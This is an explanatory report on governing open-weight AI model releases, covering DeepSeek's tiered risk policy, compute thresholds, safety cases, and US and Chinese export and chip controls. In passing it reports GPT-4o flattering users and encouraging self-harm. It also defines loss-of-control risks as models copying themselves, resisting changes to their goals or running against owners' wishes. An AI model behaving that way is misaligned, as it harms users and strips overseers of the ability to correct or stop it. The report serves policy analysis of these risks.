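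### Staged access and tracing copies

A developer that isn't sure its precautions worked can offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, and a hosted trial could supply some of that evidence.

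How much a developer learns from a hosted trial depends on the trial's length and terms. Moonshot allowed at most 12 days between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, which is long enough to notice a common fault but perhaps not a rare one. During a trial, a developer can also let customers retrain the hosted model with few restrictions and monitor the results. This gives a better idea of what strangers will do with the weights, though a careful criminal would wait until the weights could be downloaded.

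Casper and colleagues also discuss partial release, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers, so users cannot run the whole model privately. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least in small models, and the constant exchange of data with the server slows the model.

After publication, *provenance* methods can help people identify a model and trace its origin. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, but compressing, retraining or merging the model can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to test whether one descends from the other. This takes little computation for a single pair, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods work less well on models with several parents.

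These tools could help a hosting site find altered copies of a model it has removed, or help a developer enforce its licence. They are less useful against a criminal's private copy, because investigators can't trace a model they can't inspect or query. They don't prevent misuse, though they could make it easier to hold somebody responsible for it.

A related technique would let a developer prove mathematically that it had left certain data out of training, without revealing the rest of the data. The proofs currently take far too much computing power for large models, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account or test the weights.

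### What a developer could promise today

Most developers report doing very little to make weights safer before release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, in some cases in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported retraining its own model, gpt-oss, before release to test how harmful it could become. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance, though some may have done more than they documented. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

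A developer could credibly go further, especially on biology, by reporting what kinds of material it left out of the training data, how often its filter missed known examples, and how much useful ability the model lost. It could also test the model without guardrails and report how much its own experts spent trying to restore the missing knowledge. If they spent $500,000 over four months and failed, outsiders could check that claim against the published weights. The test would cover only the methods known at the time, so the developer should use a much larger budget than it expects an attacker to have.

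No developer can yet guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests once other people can modify its weights, or that a model with excellent programming skills will be useless to hackers. If a model would be safe to release only with one of those guarantees, a responsible developer has to keep the weights on its own servers.

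## Release rules based on capability, and which models they would hold back

Companies and governments have four main ways to decide which models are too dangerous to publish without guarantees that developers can't yet give. They can measure the computing power used in training, rule out models with particular dangerous abilities, compare each new model with those already available, or require the developer to justify each release. The same model can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

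### What a limit on computing power misses

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. A developer knows roughly how many calculations a training run will need before starting it, because for most language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count here.) The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover this model. California's SB 53 would not, because its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about eight times what this model needs.

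A limit of 10²⁶ operations would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The count includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If Anthropic published the weights of one of these models, SB 53 would apparently not require the safety report it requires for larger ones. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models, which suggests that a regulator would have trouble checking a developer's figure from outside.

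One reader of backslashN's post pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. So the limit may still cover the top models, but it will cover fewer as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year. It would then fall below California's limit without being any less dangerous. Distillation can also bring an equally dangerous model under the limit.

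A lower limit on the computing power used in training would catch more of the dangerous models, along with many harmless ones. No such limit can separate models trained on virology data from those whose developers filtered it out. Computing power is probably most useful for deciding which developers have to run tests, which is roughly how the EU uses it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. He meant them to slow frontier development rather than govern open releases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), likes the idea of shared measures but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. GLM-5.3's reinforcement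 learning included hacking tasks, so a limit based on loss could miss the skill that worried people.

### Three ways to judge what a model can do

An absolute rule bars the release of any model with a particular ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a pandemic virus, whatever other models can do. *Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI from the think tank CNAS, argues for this approach because the approach focuses on what Chinese models can do and "not just how far behind they are". The rule still applies when a rival publishes a more dangerous model. But someone has to decide how much help is too much, and the rule can hold back a useful model when an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face.

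A relative rule tests for marginal risk by comparing the new model with existing ones. Testers can give the models the same tasks and see which does better, without having to estimate how many people a virus might kill. However, the comparison doesn't establish whether the existing models were safe to publish.

The remaining approach is a *safety case*, which the UK's AISI has promoted. The developer makes a precise claim, gives evidence and explains how it supports the claim. A developer might claim that its model gives no significant help with pandemic viruses. Its evidence could include the share of dangerous documents its training-data filter missed, and a failed attempt by its own biologists to train the missing knowledge back into the model. A reviewer then looks for the weakest step. For instance, if the biologists had only a week to try, their failure doesn't establish the claim.

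A safety case can cover details that a fixed rule would leave out, such as a long trial on the developer's servers. But it is slow, and a small team may not be able to afford one. AI Frontiers' complaint about vague legal duties applies here too, since a developer can't know in advance what will satisfy the reviewer. Safety cases therefore make most sense for the few models that a simpler rule has already picked out.

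### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek combined several of these methods in a 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. It remains committed to open weights. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that the company wants to manage the risks of publishing weights without treating openness itself as a risk.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This category includes models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, or build and improve other AI systems.

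Before a release, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do in each domain, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that could deceive people but rarely tries from one that tries often. A low tendency to deceive is more reassuring in a hosted model than in a downloaded one, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to behave differently.

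DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so a model it offers on its own servers doesn't automatically qualify for download. Every model it plans to publish also undergoes an evaluation in which testers switch off the server-side protections that downloaders won't receive.

The company then compares the model in each domain with the strongest one that anybody can download and with the leading closed models, ignoring overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Comparing by domain is sensible because the model with the best overall score may not be the most dangerous in every domain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best overall score of any open-weight model, but Moonshot says it cut the model's hacking skills, so GLM-5.3 may well be more dangerous in that domain.

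| Tier | Ability in one risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis; protective measures; guardrail-free evaluation and consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
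| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, however its model compares with others. The company drew on red-line categories published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after the developer takes precautions. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will fail under 40 tonnes might limit traffic to 25, leaving a 15-tonne margin for mistakes in the calculation. DeepSeek requires a written record of its margin for L3 models but sets no minimum size. It relies on expert judgement and doesn't promise to publish the analysis.

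*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of DeepSeek's policy, lists what assessors must record about each danger: how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are, how much risk the release adds by itself, and how much it adds to the accumulated risk. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers protections that still work after publication, such as careful filtering of the training data. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

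DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

With each release, DeepSeek will also publish a statement confirming that it followed the policy, with a summary of the test results and its reasons for going ahead. This answers an earlier complaint in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested V3.2 for safety at all.

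The policy would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing the model that Concordia AI evaluated in November. That model was weaker than the best open-weight model in every area tested, so it would have been rated L1 in all of them. The stricter conditions will matter only when DeepSeek builds a model that surpasses all other open-weight models in at least one dangerous capability.

### How *Beyond the Binary*, OpenAI and Meta draw the line

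Özcan and colleagues proposed tiered access to models. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with scientists who apply. Other people might use it in a sandbox without access to the weights. A model would stay unreleased if no arrangement could make it safe. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, so that developers wouldn't set their own.

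Approved downloads are the weakest part of this plan. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A sandbox is safer for a very dangerous model because the weights stay on the server and researchers never have a copy to leak.

OpenAI uses absolute capability levels. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not manipulation, which DeepSeek includes. OpenAI applied the framework to gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The rules are also partly relative, because OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model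 without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to check that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone towards a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible. The second rule therefore doesn't apply to a model if another one offers the same help. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against the framework, though the framework didn't require Meta to publish one.

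### One model under each scheme

Suppose a developer has trained Model A with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and testers give each model a danger score from 0 to 100 in each domain, with guardrails off. Real tests don't produce such tidy scores, but using them here makes the rules easier to follow.

| Risk domain | Model A | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Model A's DeepSeek tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
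| Cyberattacks | 60 | 50 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 70 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 60 | L1 |

Suppose also that experts set the absolute danger line at 65 for biology and 75 for everything else, and that OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all accept these lines.

| Scheme | Can the developer publish Model A's weights? |
|---|---|
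| Computing limit of 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Absolute limit on ability | No, because of biology |
| DeepSeek's tiers | No, because it is L3 in biology and already past the red line |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Not to everyone, but approved researchers might get access |
| OpenAI's framework | No, unless its safeguards would survive publication |
| Meta's framework | No, until it reduces the biological risk |
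| Safety case | Only if the developer can show that it removed the dangerous biology |

The EU's lower computing limit would impose duties on the developer but wouldn't forbid the release. If experts moved the biology line from 65 to 80, Model A could pass under the capability-based schemes. DeepSeek would still classify it as L3, but with a margin of ten points, and the committee would have to decide whether that was enough. Where the line is set therefore matters at least as much as which scheme is chosen.

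Now suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 65 for cyberattacks. Model A still scores 60, but its cyber tier falls from L2 to L1 because the best downloadable model is now stronger. The developer still can't publish the full model's weights because of its biology score, but it might have a second version, trained without virology, that scores only 45 in biology. Before the rival's release, that version needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval because of its hacking ability. Afterwards it is L1 in all four domains, and the developer can release it under the usual procedure.

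The upper boundary also moves. If a closed company started selling a model that scored 75 in biology, the full Model A would fall from L3 to L2 in that domain and would no longer need a documented margin. Criminals would have nothing new to download, and the open release would be no safer than before, but the conditions on it would be looser. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, which limits the damage if the company does it honestly.

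Something close to the cyber example happened in 2026. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it was clearly better at hacking than any other open-weight model and clearly worse than the best closed ones, so it would have been L2 under DeepSeek's rule. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about six weeks after Kimi K3's were published, and from then on Kimi K3 would have been L1.

### Which models stay restricted, which go free and which are disputed

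Every scheme would leave most open-weight models unrestricted. These include models small enough to run on a home computer, such as the one Xe Iaso uses to summarise messages, and any model weaker in all four domains than those already available to download. A computing limit might still impose paperwork on a large, harmless model. Companies that fine-tune a published model to draft contracts would also be unrestricted in practice, provided the rule exempted changes that add no dangerous ability.

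Capability-based release rules would all hold back a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus once someone removed its guardrails. The same should apply to a model that could copy itself to other machines and keep running against its owner's wishes. DeepSeek counts this as loss of control, although Meta's 2025 framework didn't cover it. A developer might publish a version of either model without the dangerous capability if it could show that the capability was gone.

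People disagree about whether to hold back models that are strong at hacking. An absolute limit set at the level of Mythos Preview would probably have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, which did almost as well in Anthropic's tests. DeepSeek's policy might have allowed it after extra checks. GLM-5.3's tier under that policy would have depended on the test, because it beat leading closed models at finding flaws, which points to L3, but not at exploiting them, which points to L2. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, a relative rule lets weaker hacking models through, while an absolute rule at the same level would still block models as strong as GLM-5.3. Those who think GLM-5.3 did little harm will prefer the relative rule, and those who think it gave criminals a dangerous new tool will want the absolute one.

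Models that speed up AI research will probably be disputed next. Greenblatt said this ability would turn him against open release, and DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve AI systems. But this ability overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and supporters of open weights are unlikely to accept a rule that bans the best programming models.

### Developers who judge their own models

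DeepSeek chooses the tests, the models it compares itself with and the size of the safety margin. Its evaluators work separately from the teams that manage releases, which should help, but the committee that makes the final decision includes the product and operations teams. DeepSeek will also be most tempted to be lenient when leniency does the most harm. A model reaches L2 when it matches or beats every rival downloadable model in some domain, which may be when developers are most eager to adopt it. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

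Other companies' records justify the doubt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that developers still lacked basics such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for taking precautions. Honest companies can also reach different decisions about release. Özcan and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in Claude Opus 4 and kept the model closed, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

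Anyone can check the statement that DeepSeek promises with each model by retesting the published weights, but if they find a mistake, it is too late to withdraw the model. *Red Lines* proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. That could warn hospitals and banks quickly, but it too could come after thousands of people had downloaded the weights. An outside check can prevent a bad release only if it happens before the weights are published, which is the main argument for letting a government review the riskiest models first.

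### Abilities that tests miss

Transformer compares the problem to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually removed from its official page, but copies still circulate. A capability threshold is useful only if testers notice that a model has crossed it before the developer releases the weights.

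Guardrail-free evaluation makes this more likely, but it leaves the trained-in refusals in place, so a model may decline a dangerous task in the test and look less capable than it is. DeepSeek could fix much of this problem by retraining L2 and L3 models to be as dangerous as possible before testing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Small differences between models are hard to measure too. GLM-5.3 fell only six successes short of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and a rule that applies to any model matching the closed frontier would need to define whether a gap that small counts as a match. Testers might need several thousand attempts to be confident that the two models differed. A cautious developer would use the stricter tier whenever it couldn't tell, but a developer in a hurry could run a small test and report that its model hadn't matched the leader.

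Tests can also overstate danger, as the trial with 153 novices suggested, so a release limit based on biology questions could hold back models that pose little danger in a laboratory. Wider safety margins still make sense in biology than in hacking, because the damage from a pandemic is much harder to repair than the damage from a cyberattack.

### When the baseline rises

The most serious objection to relative rules is that each release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek's tiers partly avoid this because an L1 model is, by definition, weaker than the best model available and so can't raise the baseline. If every developer followed the policy, the baseline would rise only through L2 and L3 releases, which all require a red-line analysis.

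A developer that follows no such policy can weaken the rule for everyone. Suppose the danger line for hacking is 75, as before, and one careless company publishes a model that scores 85. Every model that scores less than 85 is now L1 in that domain, including those above the danger line, and L1 models don't need a red-line analysis. The security requirements in the EU's Code of Practice have the same weakness.

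Supporters of relative rules can reply that criminals already have the stronger model, so holding back a weaker one protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of something useful. This is largely right when the two models are otherwise similar. But suppose the careless company's model needs a data centre, where a cloud provider can screen customers, and a new model that scores 80 runs on a laptop. The new model is less capable, but criminals can run it without a provider screening them. Additional releases also make the first one harder to undo, because getting hosting sites to remove the original model achieves little once ten others of nearly the same strength are available.

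DeepSeek's assessors must record each model's contribution to the accumulated risk, which could reveal this kind of drift, but the policy sets no limit that would stop a release. Applying the red line to L1 models as well, at least in biology, would be a better safeguard. A developer could then still publish a hacking model that added nothing to what criminals had, but it couldn't use a rival's dangerous virology model to justify publishing another.

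## What governments restrict, and whether restrictions can be enforced

A government can require a pre-release check that product teams cannot waive. Apart from the assessment and reporting duties in EU and state law, neither the United States nor China appears to legally require one for open weights. Both have binding rules on related matters, as well as drafts and proposals that may never take effect.

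| Measure | Status | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US order on testing before release | In force since 2 June 2026 | Voluntary; doesn't mention them |
| US testing framework | Complete since August, but secret | Leaves them out, according to press reports |
| US rule on chips and remote access | In force since 19 November | Makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new models |
| US limits on using Chinese models | Mostly proposals; some limits on government purchasing | None for the general public |
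| Chinese registration duty for some technology transfers | In force since 16 October | Unclear |
| Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 October | Could cover some models sent abroad |
| Chinese tiered rules for open weights | Proposals by legal scholars | Would keep the most sensitive models in China |

### The American testing scheme

President Trump set up the American scheme with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, and its testing section gives agencies no authority to require a licence for publishing a model.

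Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and outsiders know it only through press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public.

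During the review, a company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. An open-weight developer could easily do this in the month before publication, though nobody could do it once the weights are on Hugging Face. The difficulty of controlling open models after release therefore doesn't explain why the framework leaves them out.

Politics may better explain the exemption. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption might give Chinese companies a boost the administration doesn't want.

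Reports differ on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it as covering models made by American companies, while MacCarthy thought it seemed to include Chinese ones. The difference has little practical effect, since a voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. American testers can still examine a Chinese model through its hosted service, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but they have no say in whether the developer publishes it.

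The exemption may not last. At the August meeting, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Later that month, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that didn't include open-weight AI, and its science office still had to produce a plan for AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

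### Proposals against Chinese models

The administration has considered several measures aimed at Chinese models. In 2025 it discussed an order that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. The Commerce Department weighed using its Entity List, which Axios said would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Other officials considered an advisory against using the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any developer on the list over distillation.

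A listing might achieve less than its supporters hope, because it mainly restricts what others may send to the listed company. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. A year and a half later, Hugging Face's staff could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at their company.

Rules on government purchasing are already in force. The United States has barred Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, from defence contracts since 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies having military ties. The ban applies to contracts with the company and doesn't stop people and businesses without defence contracts from downloading Qwen.

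In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. Its non-binding recommendations fall under five headings, which include building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, and penalising illicit copying. A general ban is not among the headings. A bill that senators were negotiating in September would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models.

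### Why export controls stop at publication

An export control requires people to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to particular countries or people. American rules generally do not cover knowledge that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. For example, an engineer may need a licence to email an unpublished rocket design to a colleague abroad, but not to mail her a textbook.

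The Biden administration kept this exception when it wrote the first American export rule for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025. The rule required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It didn't apply to published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model.

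Under these exceptions, a company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish the weights for the whole world, including that laboratory. Each stronger open release would also have exempted more closed models from the controls. DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness, since they loosen whenever a rival publishes something better.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and has not replaced it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights.

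The US government did manage to stop two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It is debatable whether using a model on somebody else's server counts as an export. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when a Shenzhen trade bulletin listed the change (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*).

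In that episode, one letter shut down a closed model around the world, whereas a similar letter about Kimi K3 would have left every downloaded copy running. The department could perhaps write to an American developer shortly before a model's weights became public, but nobody knows whether a court would uphold such an order.

### What China encourages and what it may restrict

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a promise that Chinese developers could keep publishing their best models. The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. Xi also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures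 against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

China's government could stop a release by law or by pressuring the company. It apparently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. One possible reason, which an engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to use such large models in a way that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models.

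Webster also doubts that Beijing fears dissidents with downloaded models. People in China must identify themselves to get online and use the large platforms, so the police could probably trace anyone who tried to organise a movement with AI's help. Gladstein's case for giving activists private models is therefore weaker in China than in countries with less surveillance. Webster thinks hacking that hurts Chinese interests is more likely to change the government's mind.

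Chinese legal scholars have suggested where the limits might go. At a meeting that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file it with a regulator.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would normally keep technology central to national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

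Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including those that could help people make biological or chemical weapons and those whose weights could be used to find security flaws. The weapons category resembles what safety advocates in other countries want, but the security category would probably cover most good programming models, including several that China is proud of.

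None of this is law. A commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea of tiers to a general audience in July, and Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang see both as signs of growing support.

The draft of 16 October is more formal. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. Of the 40, it would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state media outlet Global Times. Companies could still export the restricted technologies by following the rules. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government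 work.

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3 is very good at discovering flaws. If officials applied the restriction to whole models, Z.ai might need permission to publish GLM-5.3's successor, but GLM-5.3 is already on computers around the world.

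China's proposals cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would thus control the transfer of a model more tightly than its use on a Chinese server. The US Commerce Department did the reverse in June, when it treated hosted access as an export while published weights remained unrestricted. If China's final rules treat posting weights on a public website as deployment abroad, they could end the release of its strongest models. If they don't, a developer might avoid the rules by publishing a model's weights.

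A separate requirement to register some technology transfers in advance has applied since the day China's draft controls on AI technologies appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

### Stopping a model before release

Rules work best when they apply to the developer before release, while a regulator can still order more tests, ask for a version without the dangerous knowledge, or block publication. But a regulator can only give these orders to developers in its own country. The US government, for example, can't order the Chinese developer Moonshot to delay a release.

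The next best point of control is the supply of chips, since a company can't train a frontier model without thousands of them. The American rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, even if the data centre is in another country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they can't import. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the rule came just as American AI companies were clamping down on distillation.

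Such controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect those already published. They also apply equally to a model that will be dangerous and one that will be good at translation.

Export controls on chips may give Chinese companies more reason to publish their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing a model lets programmers elsewhere improve it at their own expense, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to it. Webster adds that a company short of chips has trouble serving customers while it trains its next model. Customers who download the model supply their own chips. Tighter controls could therefore make Chinese models weaker on average while keeping more of them open.

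### Hosting sites, cloud companies and business users

Once the weights are public, a government can still order websites to remove them. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American order would reach it. Removal makes a model harder to find and would probably stop many merely curious people. But Alibaba runs its own site for sharing models, ModelScope, and file-sharing networks would be out of reach. Hugging Face would also have to find altered copies under other names.

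Cloud companies can do more to restrict the largest models, because few criminals can run them at home. A cloud company can easily stop offering Kimi K3 as a ready-made service. Stopping a customer who rents bare processors and loads the files herself is harder, because the company would have to inspect private machines to know which model she was running. Screening customers is more practical, though a gang can use a stolen identity, rent from a small company abroad or buy its own hardware.

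Rules for business users are the easiest to enforce but do the least to prevent misuse. A bank has lawyers and auditors and will usually obey an order to stop using a Chinese model, but it was unlikely to use the model for an attack anyway. These rules address the risk that the model itself might behave in harmful ways. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways ordinary tests may miss, and that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track.

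The committee compares these models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is fair in that a cheap product can become hard to replace. It is weaker on security, because a company can run a downloaded model on a machine with no connection to its maker, though the weights could still contain hidden faults.

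A ban on business use might also change what Chinese developers publish. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company could enter the American market only by being open, since customers there "just don't accept your API". If American companies couldn't use the weights either, Z.ai would have less reason to publish them, though it might still do so for customers elsewhere.

### Copies already on private machines

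A government has almost no way to stop someone from using a copy of an open-weight model on a private machine, because the police would first have to find out who had one. Making possession a crime would frighten companies and universities into deleting their copies, but it would do little to deter a gang that already commits extortion.

Governments can still punish misuse and strengthen the targets. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. It also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These measures work equally well whichever country the model came from, and they move some of the cost of defence from the victims to the government.

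### Do bans stop only lawful users?

The journalist Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while criminals abroad downloaded the files anyway. MacCarthy compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that many countries banned guns and became safer. He argues that most people would have to get a dangerous model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud, and that American law can reach both. In his view, a ban would push the model onto the dark web, where few ordinary users would go.

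Guns are a poor comparison because each one has to be made and carried to its buyer, while a file can be copied almost for free. MacCarthy's other example, images of child abuse, is closer because those are files too. Criminals still trade them, but the law keeps them off ordinary websites and lets the police arrest people for possessing them. Unlike a ban on those images, though, a ban on a programming model takes a useful tool from everyone who obeys the law.

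Peng is right about organised criminals and states, and MacCarthy is right about people with less skill or patience. Which group matters more depends on the danger. Professional gangs do much of the damage in ransomware, and they would find a copy of a banned model. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus is dangerous mainly because it helps people who couldn't manage alone, and some of them might fail to find the model, remove its refusals or rent a server. A ban would therefore protect the public better against such a model than against a hacking model.

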